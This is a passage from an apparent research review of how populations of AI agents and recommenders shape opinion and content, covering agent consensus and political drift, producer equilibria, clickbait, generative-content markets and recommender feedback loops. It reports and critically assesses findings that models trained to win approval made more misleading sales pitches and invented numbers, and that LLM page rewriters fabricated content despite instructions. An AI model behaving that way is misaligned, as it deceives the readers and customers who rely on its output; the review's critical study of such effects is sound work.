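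The two studies found different effects of sampling temperature. De Marzo and colleagues tried values of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 and saw no substantial difference in the response curve, while Okawa found temperature decisive. This may be because Okawa tested temperatures up to 1.5, or because the studies used different models and prompts. Much of the randomness in De Marzo and colleagues' agents may also have come from the random names in their prompts rather than from sampling. Raising the temperature is therefore not a reliable way to prevent a biased consensus in every system.

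### Discussions in which agents give reasons

*Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) let agents argue with one another, whereas the agents discussed so far saw only bare choices. It simulated over 10,000 communities, mostly of 32 agents, that exchanged messages for eight rounds. The main experiments used four small models: GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3n E4B, Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each community considered either a competition mathematics problem with two possible answers or a political statement to agree or disagree with. For the political statements, each agent received a profile of a person, including that person's politics. For the mathematics problems, each agent received the worked solution to a different problem.

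In each round, every agent answered five times, and the average became its opinion, a number from −1 to 1. It then wrote a two-sentence message giving its position and main reason. A fixed network determined who received the message and whether the recipient saw it as coming from someone it tended to agree or disagree with. Agents remembered only the latest messages.

El and colleagues describe each community by two numbers. Net opinion is the average of the agents' opinions, and conviction is the average of the squared opinions, which is high when agents hold firm views on either side. A community is in indifference when conviction is low, in polarization when conviction is high but net opinion is small, and in consensus when both are large. Communities mostly began in indifference, and conviction rose with every model on both kinds of question. The movement from indifference towards consensus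 is informative, but the overall share of observations in each regime is not, because the researchers drew the boundaries so that each regime contained about a third of them.

Discussion improved accuracy on the mathematics problems. With all four models, more communities switched from a wrong majority to a right one than the reverse. However, the initial vote was a weak baseline, because the agents had to answer immediately and without any working. The messages then gave them reasons that they had not been allowed to work out beforehand. The experiment therefore does not show that discussion is more accurate than a single agent that works through the problem before answering.

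Conformity without good reasons can also lead agents to wrong answers. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, reports that later preprints found models conforming to incorrect answers. Even in El and colleagues' mathematics groups, one shift was unrelated to which answer was correct. The correct answer was equally likely to be in either of two positions, yet the share of Llama's answers in one position fell from 39% to 16% during the discussions. The groups already favoured the other position, and discussion made that preference much stronger.

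### Social temperature

To explain these movements, El and colleagues adapted the Ising model, which physicists use to describe how atoms in a magnet align with their neighbours. In its basic form, the probability that agent i answers +1 in the next round is

P(s_i = +1) = σ((β Σ_j J_ij s_j + g_i)/𝒯).

Each s_j is another agent's current answer, +1 or −1. J_ij is 1 for a friendly connection, −1 for an unfriendly one and 0 for none. The term g_i is the agent's own predisposition, which depends on its profile and the question. The function σ turns the total into a probability. It has the same S-shape as De Marzo and colleagues' response curve, so the model is that curve with a network and individual predispositions added.

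The remaining symbol, 𝒯, is the social temperature, which is the amount of noise in how agents respond to one another. It is a property of the fitted equation, not a setting of the language model. The researchers fitted the equation to observed discussions with 𝒯 set to 1, then simulated it at 41 temperatures from 0.05 to 20. Agents ignore one another at high temperatures, which keeps the net opinion near zero, while at low temperatures a community settles into and stays in one arrangement. The net opinion fluctuates most at a critical temperature between these extremes. For every model and both kinds of question, 𝒯 = 1 was below the average critical temperature, so indifference was unstable and conviction tended to build up.

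The version that fits best gives friendly and unfriendly connections separate strengths. With every model, agents moved strongly towards the views of their friendly connections. Unfriendly connections barely repelled them, and in six of the eight combinations of model and question type, agents moved slightly towards the views of those they supposedly disagreed with. This helps to explain why consensus was more common than lasting division. In other experiments, *From Single to Societal* (Li, Liu and Feng, 2026) found that agents conform more to others with the same persona.

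On questions it had not seen, the equation predicted agents' next answers with a balanced accuracy of 75 to 86%, compared with 50% for assuming that no agent changes its answer. Given only the initial answers, it predicted the following rounds with 61 to 77% accuracy by the same measure. It was about as good at predicting the next answer in a mixed community of 64 agents running on the much newer GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 Flash. But communities with the same agents, question and network often ended differently when the researchers ran them again, so the equation is better at forecasting the mix of outcomes than how a single community will end up. It also ignores the content of the messages, so it cannot identify which arguments changed an agent's answer.

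### Drifting right or left

The political discussions have no correct answers, so El and colleagues recorded which way the communities leaned. To cancel out any tendency to agree, they used six statements for which agreement is the right-leaning answer and six for which it is the left-leaning one.

| Model | Communities leaning right at the start | After eight rounds | Switched from left to right | Switched from right to left |
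|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n E4B | 75% | 96% | 23% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 52% | 67% | 33% | 18% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30% | 37% | 8% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | slightly below 53% | 13% | 15% |

Three of the four models drifted to the right. Since the agents had fixed profiles and no long-term memory, the messages are the only plausible cause of a systematic change between rounds. Majority-following does not explain all of the drift, because most GPT-4o mini communities started on the left but the drift was to the right. The table covers 1,920 communities, but they all discussed the same twelve statements, so a few unusual statements could account for much of the result.

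*Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* (Coppolillo, Manco and Aiello, 2026) found that when two AI agents shared a strong political opinion, conservative pairs produced messages supporting the opposite side far more often than liberal pairs. Each pair exchanged 20 messages in a chatroom. The researchers repeated this 50 times for each side of eight topics, including abortion, gun control and healthcare, with nine models from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the small Zephyr 7B. Another model, Llama 3 70B, classified the stance of each message. The researchers counted any message supporting the opposite side as bias, because two agents that agree have no reason to change their minds. When Mixtral agents discussed climate change, 92% of conservative conversations contained a liberal message, and no liberal conversation contained a conservative one.

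The study's design makes the drift look larger or more certain than it is. Whenever the classifier detected a new opinion, the program rewrote the agent's instructions to match, so a single classification error could cause a lasting change. The drift was also less one-sided when Gemini 2.0 Flash classified the same Mixtral conversations. It found liberal drift in 93% of the conservative conversations and conservative drift in 30% of the liberal ones.

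Coppolillo and colleagues also conclude that ordinary questionnaires miss this bias, since most models kept to their assigned opinion when asked directly. But they averaged the questionnaire answers over ten attempts and took the largest deviation from each conversation. The largest of many readings will usually exceed an average even if conversation has no effect. This cannot easily explain why the bias was towards the liberal side, however, because random error would not by itself favour that side.

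The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. El and colleagues started with a mixture of political profiles and followed the balance of the whole group. Coppolillo and colleagues started at one extreme and looked for any movement towards the other. If a model has a moderate default position on some issue, agents told to be strongly conservative would drift left towards it, and a mostly left-leaning group would drift right towards it. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (Nasim and Fay, 2026) cites evidence that populations of language models have model-specific defaults. A moderate default could explain GPT-4o mini's drift to the right, but it does not easily explain Gemma's, because Gemma's groups began on the right and moved further right. Gemma's default on these statements may itself lie on the right, or its groups may have amplified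 their initial majorities.

The two studies also have no models in common. Where they used the same model family, they chose different versions or sizes. Coppolillo and colleagues used GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, while El and colleagues used GPT-4o mini and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The prompts differ in how strongly they keep an agent to its original view. A detailed profile that never changes does this more strongly than an instruction that the program rewrites each time the agent seems to change its mind. El and colleagues' agents also answered with a single word, so nobody had to infer their views from free text.

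The choice of questions probably matters as much. El and colleagues kept the statements on which their agents' answers varied most, since discussion cannot move agents that always answer alike. Coppolillo and colleagues chose topics on which American liberals and conservatives differ, and on some of these the evidence favours one side. One of their liberal statements is that human activity is the main cause of global warming, so an agent that drifts towards it may be returning to what it learned about the climate in training rather than showing a general left-wing bias.

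Nasim and Fay's experiments support this caution. When nobody was trying to persuade a population, the drift in its average opinion varied substantially across the eight claims. Opinions within these populations consistently became less diverse, whichever way the average moved. Growing agreement is therefore a more general result than drift in any particular political direction.

Neither political study shows whether language models as a class lean right or left in discussion, how people would behave in the same discussions, or how agents behave on a real platform such as Moltbook. Coppolillo and colleagues also cannot separate the effect of having a partner from that of writing many messages, because they did not have single agents write equally long series alone. El and colleagues can attribute the change to messages, but they have no neutral end point for judging whether the final balance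 is biased. They compare it with the group's own starting position, which already reflects the model's leanings and the mix of profiles.

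## What happens to content when AI producers compete for the same attention?

When producers compete for the same audience, a change by one affects what the others have to beat. Economists analyse such contests by looking for an equilibrium, a state in which no producer would gain by changing only its own behaviour. The content at equilibrium may be far from what people want.

### When producers all make the same thing

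Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022), in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, describe each user and each item by a vector, which is a list of numbers. With two numbers, a film's vector might give the amount of drama and comedy it offers, and a user's vector how much that user cares about each. The value of item p to user u is the inner product of the two vectors,

⟨u, p⟩ = u₁p₁ + u₂p₂.

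The platform shows each user the item with the highest value for that user. A producer earns 1 for every user it wins and pays a one-off cost of ‖p‖^β, where ‖p‖ = √(p₁² + p₂²) is the length of the item's vector. The vector's length represents quality and its direction represents genre. The exponent β, which is at least 1, determines how steeply cost rises with quality.

Suppose one user cares only about drama, (1, 0), and another cares only about comedy, (0, 1). A generic item (1, 1) gives each of them a value of 1. Its length is √2, so it costs (√2)^β = 2^(β/2) to produce. Two niche items, one for each user, would give the users the same value and cost 1 each, or 2 in total. The generic item costs 1.41 when β = 1, 2 when β = 2 and 2.83 when β = 3, so it is cheaper than the two niche items only when β is below 2.

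No producer pays the combined cost, so this comparison does not by itself determine what competitors will do. Producers cannot all make the same fixed item, because any of them could then win both users by improving it slightly, so at equilibrium they vary their quality at random. If they all make the generic mixture, competition pushes expected profit down to zero. An item of length q then beats all its rivals with probability q^β/2, because winning both users earns 2 and the expected revenue, 2 × q^β/2 = q^β, must equal the item's cost.

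Now let one producer switch to pure drama with an item of length v. A generic item of length q is worth only q/√2 to the drama fan, so the newcomer wins that fan whenever all its rivals' items are shorter than √2 × v. As long as this probability is below 1, the newcomer's expected profit is

(√2 × v)^β/2 − v^β = v^β × (2^(β/2 − 1) − 1).

The profit is positive only if β is greater than 2, the point at which Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that single-genre equilibria end. The number of producers doesn't affect this threshold, because when there are more of them, each invests less, and the chance of beating them all at a given quality stays the same.

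If the angle between the two users' tastes is θ, the threshold becomes 2/(1 − cos θ). It is 4 at 60 degrees and grows without limit as the tastes converge, because one item can then please both users at little extra cost. Above the threshold, two producers facing users with perpendicular tastes choose among all possible mixtures of drama and comedy, rather than dividing into one genre each. Each spends 2/β and wins one user on average, so at β = 4 each makes a profit of 0.5. They can profit because specialisation softens competition, which would drive profits to zero if all producers made the same genre.

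These producers are identical and have no taste of their own, yet together they can supply a single genre that neither user would have picked. This homogenization is a large departure from the users' tastes, but it need not be harmful, since below the threshold the generic item delivers the same value for less money.

In Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, which was not designed with AI producers in mind, cheaper production does not by itself make content generic. A tool that halved the cost of every item would leave the threshold for specialisation unchanged, because generic and niche items would become cheaper in the same proportion. To affect specialisation, the tool would have to change how fast cost rises with quality. A language model that is competent at everything might well slow that rise, but this is a guess. Jagadeesan and colleagues estimated thresholds from the ratings that 943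 users gave to 1,682 films, but they had no data on what producers pay. They found that specialisation becomes more likely when the recommender describes tastes with more numbers, so the platform's design also affects how varied the supply is.

### When the platform rewards engagement

In that model the platform knows what each user values, but real platforms usually have to rely on a proxy such as clicks, retweets or viewing time. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who can raise engagement in two ways. They can improve quality, which users like but which takes a lot of effort, or they can use tricks such as sensational headlines, which take less effort but which users dislike. Users reject any item that leaves them worse off than doing something else, and the platform recommends the most engaging item that the user would accept.

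In an example with invented numbers, an item made with no effort and no tricks is worth 1 to the user. Each unit of quality raises that value by 1 and each unit of tricks lowers it by 1, but both add 1 to engagement. The creator gains 1 from winning the recommendation, and gives up 1 for each unit of quality and 0.1 for each unit of tricks.

A creator that has put in quality q can add up to 1 + q units of tricks before the user leaves. Tricks raise engagement with less effort than quality does, so a serious competitor adds all 1 + q units. The item is then worth 1 + q − (1 + q) = 0 to the user, whatever its quality. If the platform picked at random among acceptable items, creators would have no reason to put effort into quality or tricks, and users would get the plain item worth 1. Immorlica and colleagues prove that ranking by engagement can leave users worse off than random recommendations.

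In the example, better content also contains more tricks, because the allowance, 1 + q, rises with quality. Immorlica and colleagues proved that quality and tricks rise together at equilibrium and found the same correlation in a set of Twitter posts. A filter that removes content with many tricks would therefore tend to remove the better content too.

More surprisingly, making a ranking harder to game can lower the quality of what people see. No creator will put in more effort than the prize is worth, so in the example q + 0.1 × (1 + q) cannot exceed 1, and quality can reach at most about 0.82. If each unit of tricks takes 0.5 units of effort instead of 0.1, that maximum falls to 0.33, because creators still need the tricks to compete and have less effort left for quality.

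Ranking by quality can do better, sometimes even on engagement, but it requires the platform to observe quality directly, which it often cannot do. The model also leaves out deception, because its users know exactly what an item is worth to them before they open it. Much real clickbait works only because people can't judge an item's worth until they have opened it.

### When everyone can use the same generator

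A generative model adds a free alternative to making content. Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, imagines consumers and creators spread over a range of tastes within one topic, such as different ways to picture a dog with a ball. A creator can make an item to their own taste by hand, at a cost, or publish a random draw from the generator for nothing. Each item earns its creator

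(1 − γ) × (p/q)^α,

where p is the density of consumers with that taste, q is the density of content that serves it, γ is the platform's share of revenue, and α, between 0 and 1, determines how strongly scarcity is rewarded. Crowded tastes pay badly and neglected ones pay well.

Market forces only partly fill the gaps the generator leaves. If the content matched consumers' tastes exactly, p/q would be 1 everywhere and every item would earn the same. Producing content by hand would then earn nothing extra to cover its cost, so everyone would switch to the generator. The content would then follow the generator's distribution, which doesn't match consumers' tastes. Chaimanowong concludes that the mix is always distorted unless the generator reproduces those tastes perfectly, which no model trained on finite data does.

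Chaimanowong works through a case in which consumers' tastes are spread evenly but the generator favours one half of the range. If the generator devotes only 10% of its output to the other half, the formulas imply that this neglected half ends up with about 14% of all content. Only about one in eleven of the creators who share the neglected tastes still work by hand, because the gap in supply has to be wide before their work is profitable. If the generator improves and devotes 15% of its output to the neglected half, the remaining creators there also stop working by hand, and the half's share of content rises only to 15%. The platform loses about 8% of its revenue in the first case, which understates how drastic the distortion is for half the audience.

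In this example, the generator has an individual bias, and competition partly corrects it. The extra content made by hand moves the total slightly closer to the reference than the generator's own output is. But the shared generator still causes the distortion, because before it arrived every creator worked by hand and content matched tastes.

The proposed remedy is a fixed bonus for any item that earns more than a set threshold. Items that serve neglected tastes earn more, so the bonus goes to content in short supply, and the platform doesn't need to detect which items are machine-made. Chaimanowong simulated this with a poorly trained image-style generator and 26,500 creators. The platform earned 0.781 per consumer without the bonus and 0.862 with it, or 0.806 after paying the bonuses. Perfectly matched content would have earned it 0.9.

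A real platform probably would not choose to pay the bonus. The simulation gives the platform 90% of revenue, while Chaimanowong puts typical commissions at 30 to 45%. Under the published profit formula, with the other settings of the two-halves case unchanged, a bonus pays for itself only if the platform keeps more than about 64% of revenue. At a realistic commission, the platform would earn more by tolerating the distortion, and somebody else would have to fund the correction. The model also assumes that steering the generator towards a neglected taste takes creators effort. If steering becomes nearly effortless, the gaps should shrink.

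Yao, Li and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic in *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition*. In their model, creators divide the traffic on each topic in proportion to their contributions. The AI's contribution is a × s^b, where s is the total human output on the topic, a is the AI's efficiency and b is between 0 and 1. The AI learns from people, so its contribution shrinks if they stop producing. Yao and colleagues prove that a market with one AI competitor has exactly one equilibrium if the AI's output grows with human output at least as fast as the audience does.

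A stable outcome may still not match what people want. In this model the AI's share of a topic is a/(a + s^(1−b)), where s is the amount of human content, so the share rises as human output falls. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the AI has 9% of a topic with 100 units of human content and 33% of a topic with 4. The AI's share is therefore largest where people write least, whereas Chaimanowong's generator neglects minority tastes. These results can be compatible, because an AI might supply most of the content on an obscure topic and still cover only the most common tastes within it. Yao and colleagues represent each creator's output on a topic by a single number, so their model cannot show that loss of variety.

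### Training a model to win approval

The theoretical models take a producer's methods as given. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training a language model to beat rivals changes its honesty. Two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3 8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronics, campaign statements from the biographies of candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts from news articles. Their instructions were to stay faithful to the source.

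For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two versions. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then simulated twenty people, who each read both versions, wrote down their thoughts and chose one. The simulated people were based on short character sketches, some of fictional characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. In the simpler training method, El and Zou trained the model to reproduce the version the majority preferred, along with the reasoning that had led to it. A second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the audience's written thoughts. Each task used 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

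The gains were modest. Against its untrained version, the best trained model for each task won 56.3% of direct contests in sales, 54.9% in elections and 57.5% on social media. A 50% win rate would mean no improvement, and Qwen barely improved at selling.

El and Zou looked for side effects by having a larger model, GPT-4o, answer a fixed question about each message. These probes covered deceptive selling, populist language, encouragement of unsafe behaviour, and "disinformation", which meant any number or quantity not in the source. The table gives the share of messages GPT-4o flagged before and after training with text feedback, with the relative change in brackets.

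| Probe | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91% → 1.27% (+40%) | 2.28% → 2.60% (+14%) |
| Populism in elections | 26.69% → 29.87% (+12%) | 23.02% → 24.97% (+8%) |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70% → 7.23% (+27%) | 5.08% → 6.41% (+26%) |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | 1.60% → 1.86% (+16%) | 0.98% → 1.37% (+40%) |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66% → 4.79% (+189%) | 7.78% → 5.53% (−29%) |

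The relative figures are far more alarming than the absolute ones. El and Zou's abstract features Llama's 14% rise in misrepresentation, which amounts to three or four more flagged pitches out of 1,024. They also pair gains and harms from different training runs in the abstract. They list a 6.3% increase in sales with the 14% rise, but the model with the 6.3% gain had a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation. For elections, they combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

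El and Zou's standard deviations come from running the probes three times, so they don't include the variation from retraining the models or choosing other items. A second set of experiments gives an idea of how large that variation is. El and Zou replaced the character sketches with bare demographic profiles (age, sex, education, income and so on) and measured the untrained models again. The writing instructions don't mention the audience, so the untrained models should have scored about the same. But Llama's rate of disinformation on social media fell from 7.78% to 5.86%, and Qwen's rose from 1.66% to 2.70%. Llama's apparent improvement in the table is only slightly larger than the gap between its two untrained scores.

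Qwen's rise to 4.79% is well outside this range, and Qwen reached the same figure with the demographic audience. The evidence for the other effects is weaker. With the demographic audience, populism and misrepresentation still rose on average, but disinformation in elections did not change and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. In the main experiments, 18 of the 20 combinations of model, training method and probe moved in the harmful direction. Most of the individual changes are small enough to be chance, but the overall pattern is hard to dismiss entirely.

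Disinformation rates on social media started between 1.7% and 7.8% across the two models and two audiences, and after text feedback all four were between 4.8% and 5.7%. This may be because GPT-4o mini simulated every audience, and both models moved towards the amount of specific detail it responds to best. Four rates are too few to establish this, but it would explain a rise in one model and a fall in the other better than a general increase in dishonesty would.

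### Competition or just optimization?

El and Zou attribute the harmful changes to competitive pressure, but their design cannot separate the effects of competition from those of optimizing for approval. Both versions of every message came from the same model, and no rival adapted in response. The training used choices between pairs of texts, much like the data developers use to make ordinary chatbots more agreeable. A model trained on ratings of individual texts, with no rival text for comparison, might have changed in the same way.

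El and Zou did not run three controls that would help interpret their results. Training on a randomly chosen version of each message would show how much of the change comes from fine-tuning alone. Training on individual ratings would remove the comparison. Training two models against each other over many rounds would add the escalation that the word "competition" implies.

A simpler mechanism is enough to explain the invented numbers. The simulated readers saw the two posts but not the source article, so they couldn't penalize a fabricated death toll, which might have made a post more vivid. In one example, the article reported at least 78 deaths and the trained model wrote 80. El and Zou acknowledge that real readers can draw on outside knowledge and might punish such errors. The probe may also flag true numbers that don't appear in the source.

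El and Zou also asked people to choose between pitches from the trained and untrained Llama. People preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the result with simulated customers. This result is less certain than the reported p-value of 0.00016 suggests, because the significance test treats the choices as independent, although they came from 38 people judging 49 pairs of pitches. The result also concerns only persuasion in sales. Nobody tested whether training on real people's choices makes the models less honest.

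The experiment bears on collective bias only indirectly, because the change can be detected by testing the trained model on its own. It is an individual bias caused by the market. It matters for a population because sellers have an incentive to train their models this way, since a seller that does so gains a few percentage points over one that doesn't. If every seller did the same, the advantage would largely cancel out, but any increase in misleading pitches would remain.

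### Rewriting pages for an AI ranker

Gao and colleagues' simulation of web pages does include a whole population of producers. It studies generative engine optimization, the practice of editing content so that AI search systems and assistants use it more. According to Gao and colleagues, Aggarwal and colleagues named the field in 2024 and found that adding statistics, quotations and citations could make a page considerably more visible in AI answers. The same year, Kumar and Lakkaraju showed that strategic changes to a product description could alter what a language model recommends. Later tools infer what kinds of content an engine favors and rewrite pages automatically. Most of this research examines how one page can gain an advantage, whereas Gao and colleagues let many pages adapt over 20 rounds.

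The loop is the same as in the opening case. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranks the five to ten pages for each query five times in shuffled order, and the program averages the positions. A classifier then finds the winners' five most distinctive features, and the winners' average on these features becomes the target. GPT-5.4 mini rewrites some losing pages towards the target, with instructions to keep the facts and invent nothing. Every five rounds, Claude Haiku 4.5 scores each page's quality from 1 to 5.

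Ranking is a reasonable stand-in for visibility here. When the ranking model wrote answers with citations, a page it cited had outranked a page it did not cite about 85% of the time.

The main measure, which Gao and colleagues call quality–ranking alignment, is the rank correlation between a page's closeness to the target and its quality score. The table gives this correlation, average quality and homogeneity before the first rewrite and after the last round. Homogeneity is the average similarity in meaning between pages that compete for the same query.

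| Domain | Alignment | Quality (1–5) | Homogeneity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 → 0.063 | 3.51 → 3.62 | 0.731 → 0.720 |
| Video games | 0.129 → 0.062 | 2.27 → 2.23 | 0.334 → 0.348 |
| Books | 0.022 → 0.004 | 3.02 → 2.84 | 0.406 → 0.419 |
| Web | 0.202 → 0.095 | 2.91 → 2.83 | 0.513 → 0.517 |
| News | 0.164 → 0.060 | 2.20 → 2.19 | 0.517 → 0.524 |
| Debate | 0.104 → 0.039 | 3.03 → 3.03 | 0.626 → 0.628 |

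Gao and colleagues report a mean fall of 0.068 and lower final alignment in every domain, and the round-by-round figures confirm both. They also say that quality was nearly unchanged in several domains and rose in retail, but they don't mention that it fell by 0.18 in books, the largest change in either direction.

Homogeneity hardly changed in CHASE, and retail pages became slightly less alike. This doesn't necessarily contradict the theory that producers serving a single user, or in this case a single ranker, should all aim in the same direction. The target consisted of features such as length, number of paragraphs and use of bold type, and the rewriter had to preserve the facts. Pages could therefore converge in form without converging in meaning, and the homogeneity score would hardly change.

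Most of the decline in alignment came early. The average over the six domains fell from 0.122 to 0.068 in the first five rounds, after each losing page had been rewritten once or twice on average, and then fluctuated, ending at 0.054. In news, alignment was higher at round 15 (0.191) than at the start, but dropped to 0.060 by round 20. Swings of this size are unsurprising with only 20 queries, or 100 to 200 pages, per domain. A correlation calculated from 150 pages has a standard error of about 0.08, which is larger than the average fall. Better evidence of a decline is that alignment fell in all six domains, which would happen only once in 64 times if alignment were equally likely to rise or fall.

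Also, part of the fall may reflect a change in what the researchers were measuring. The program refits the classifier in each round, so the target at the end may involve different features from the target at the start. In retail, for example, the leading features changed from word count and distinctiveness to bold type and readability.

In one of their two controls, Gao and colleagues continued the ranking but nobody rewrote the pages. They report that homogeneity did not change, which was inevitable because the pages stayed the same. They don't give the alignment figures for this control, which would have been more useful because they would show how much that measure varies without any rewriting.

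The other control, with randomly chosen targets, is more informative, but its starting points differ from those of the main experiment. In debate, alignment began at 0.009 with random targets and at 0.104 in the main runs, so the control had almost no room to fall. Retail offers the fairest comparison because the starting points were close. Alignment there barely changed with random targets, going from 0.096 to 0.097, but fell from 0.110 to 0.063 with targets taken from the winners. This supports the claim that trying to rank higher causes the divergence, although the evidence comes from one domain and three control runs.

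Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked 3,472 rewrites and found fabricated content in 3.4% of them, despite the instruction to invent nothing. Gao and colleagues point out that the problem did not get worse over time, but errors can accumulate even at a constant rate. A page that never reaches the top tenth goes through nearly six rewrites in 20 rounds, so if fabrications occur independently, about 18% of such pages would receive at least one. The instructions probably contribute, because they require more citations or expert quotations whenever the winning pages have more of them, and when a page has none to add, the only way to comply is to make something up.

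The quality scores may not pick this up. Three people rated 60 of the pages, and their ratings correlated at 0.58 with Claude Haiku's. That is respectable, but the scores could still miss many errors that a quick reader would also miss. The scoring prompt gave the model only the query and the page, with no sources to check claims against.

Gao and colleagues also gave all their publishers the same clean estimate of what ranks well, whereas real site owners have to guess from scattered and delayed results. Their differing guesses might spread the rewriting over more features and slow the divergence. The simulation also keeps the ranker fixed. A real operator that noticed the decline could adjust the ranker, but if it retrained the ranker on users' clicks, the training data would come from pages that publishers had already rewritten to rank well.

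## How do recommenders that learn from their own effects change what a population sees?

A recommender picks the posts, products or songs each person sees, usually by predicting which ones that person will choose. People mostly click on what it has shown them, so a recommender trained on clicks learns partly from its own earlier output, even if publishers never rewrite a page.

The recommender scores every available item for each user and displays the highest-scoring ones. The user picks something, from that list or elsewhere, and the platform logs the pick. The platform periodically retrains the recommender on the enlarged log, perhaps daily or monthly, and the new scores determine the next lists. The log records that a user chose a song, but usually not whether the user would have chosen it without the recommendation. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding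 in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, call this algorithmic confounding, because the data mix what people like with what the previous version of the system showed them.

### Two equally good items

Suppose items A and B are equally good, but A starts with 51 clicks and B with 49. The platform puts A in the top slot because it has more clicks, and the top slot attracts more clicks whatever it contains. Chaney and colleagues' simulations give the nth slot a weight of n^−0.8, which approximates how people respond to ranked lists, so the first slot has a weight of 1 and the second about 0.57. If users divide their clicks in proportion to these weights, A gets 63.5% of them and B gets 36.5%.

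The table gives A's expected share of all clicks so far, with 100 new clicks between one retraining and the next.

| Retrainings | Leader gets the top slot | Slots assigned at random | Only the leader is shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.0% | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| 1 | 57.3% | 50.5% | 75.5% |
| 2 | 59.3% | 50.3% | 83.7% |
| 10 | 62.4% | 50.1% | 95.5% |

When the leader gets the top slot, its lead grows by about 27 clicks every round, but its share levels off at 63.5% because the second slot still gets some clicks. B would have gained the same advantage if it had started with the two extra clicks. After one round, the chance that B is ahead by luck is about one in a thousand.

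The gap stops growing if the platform assigns slots at random. It also closes if the platform puts A on top for a percentage of users equal to A's share of past clicks. With 51% of past clicks, A would then get only 50.3% of the next ones. As with the response curve for opinions, a lead grows only if the leader's share of what comes next is larger than its current share.

The platform could instead correct the data by dividing each item's clicks by the share its slot normally attracts. A's 63.5 clicks and B's 36.5 would then count equally, so A's recorded lead would stay small and chance could reverse it. But the item that is ahead, even slightly, still gets the better slot, so correcting the data does not by itself give the two items equal exposure in each round.

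Even when one item is better, it does not necessarily win. B has to be more than 1/0.57, or about 1.74, times as attractive as A to catch up from the second slot. Lerman describes a similar result from MusicLab, an experiment with human listeners that ranked songs by unknown artists according to earlier downloads. A few songs dominated, but the successful songs varied widely between identical set-ups, and quality, measured in a control condition, predicted popularity poorly.

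Some platforms limit the feedback loop by letting items expire. Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure*, simulated 1,000 social media users for 60 days, with posts dropping out of feeds after 72 hours. Ranking posts by number of reactions still concentrated visibility on those that got early reactions. Collaborative filtering, which recommends what users with similar histories liked, spread visibility widely. Creators can also keep an advantage after a post expires. When feeds favoured followed accounts and ranked posts by popularity, creators who already had many followers got a disproportionate share of visibility.

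### Training once and training repeatedly

Chaney and colleagues built an early simulation of the full cycle. Each of 100 users with fixed tastes chose one item per round for 100 rounds, based on its appeal and its position in the list. Ten new items arrived every round. The recommenders ranked items by popularity, by their attributes, by friends' choices, or by matrix factorization, which estimates both tastes and attributes from past choices. For comparison, the researchers added a random recommender and an ideal one that had access to everyone's tastes.

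They paired each user with the most similar other user and calculated the Jaccard index, the number of items both had chosen divided by the number that at least one had chosen. If two people choose ten items each and have five in common, the index is 5/15, or 0.33. People with similar tastes should choose some of the same items, so the researchers compared the result with the overlap under ideal recommendations.

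Recommenders trained only once made users' choices slightly too similar, but the effect faded. When recommenders were retrained every round, the excess similarity kept growing for all of them except the random one, and users did not get better items. Users whose choices became most like their neighbours' tended to get the least value from those choices.

Retraining is the likely cause, but the two set-ups also differed in their initial data. The recommenders trained once learned from 50 rounds of choices made before any trained recommender was in place, while the retrained ones started with only ten. The lack of benefit to users is partly a result of the simulation's design, because the simulated users knew about 98% of an item's value before choosing it, so a recommender had little to reveal. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that reweighting the data to offset the influence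 of recommendations could make users both less alike and better off.

### The diversity paradox

Several studies of recommenders report a diversity paradox, in which each person's consumption becomes more varied while the population's becomes less varied. Suppose ten people each read only one author, and no two read the same one. A recommender then leads all ten to try the same two bestselling authors as well. Everyone now reads three authors instead of one, but if they buy one book by each, those two authors account for 20 of the 30 purchases.

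*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) examines how this develops over time by starting from real consumption records and simulating the next 24 months. The Amazon data covers 1,021 shoppers and 1,448 items, which appear to be product categories such as coffee rather than individual products. The data from the music service Last.fm covers 366 listeners and 9,254 artists. The simulation determined what each person consumed each day, using the amounts from the real records.

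The main setting was the adoption rate, the probability that a user takes the next item from the recommender's list of 20 instead of choosing independently. The researchers tried rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. Users who chose independently drew from a pool made up of 40% currently popular items, 40% items they had often chosen before and 20% items they had never tried. The probability of choosing item i from the pool was proportional to e^(V_i/τ), where τ reflects how much the user explores and V_i is the item's appeal:

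V_i = c + G × log(1 + s_i) + λ/(1 + s_i) + noise.

Here s_i is how often the whole population has consumed the item, G is how uneven this user's past consumption is, and λ sets a bonus for rare items. The user's average activity, c, is the same for every item, so it doesn't affect the choice. Because the choice depends on s_i, popularity influences even users who never follow a recommendation.

Barlacchi and colleagues compared eight recommenders. ItemKNN recommends items that often appear in the same histories as the user's past choices. BPR and NeuMF learn numerical profiles of users and items, while NGCF, SpectralCF and SGL analyse the network that links users to items. DeepFM and DCN-V2 also use information such as age or product category. The simulation retrained each recommender every month on the choices it had helped produce, and the researchers ran each combination five times.

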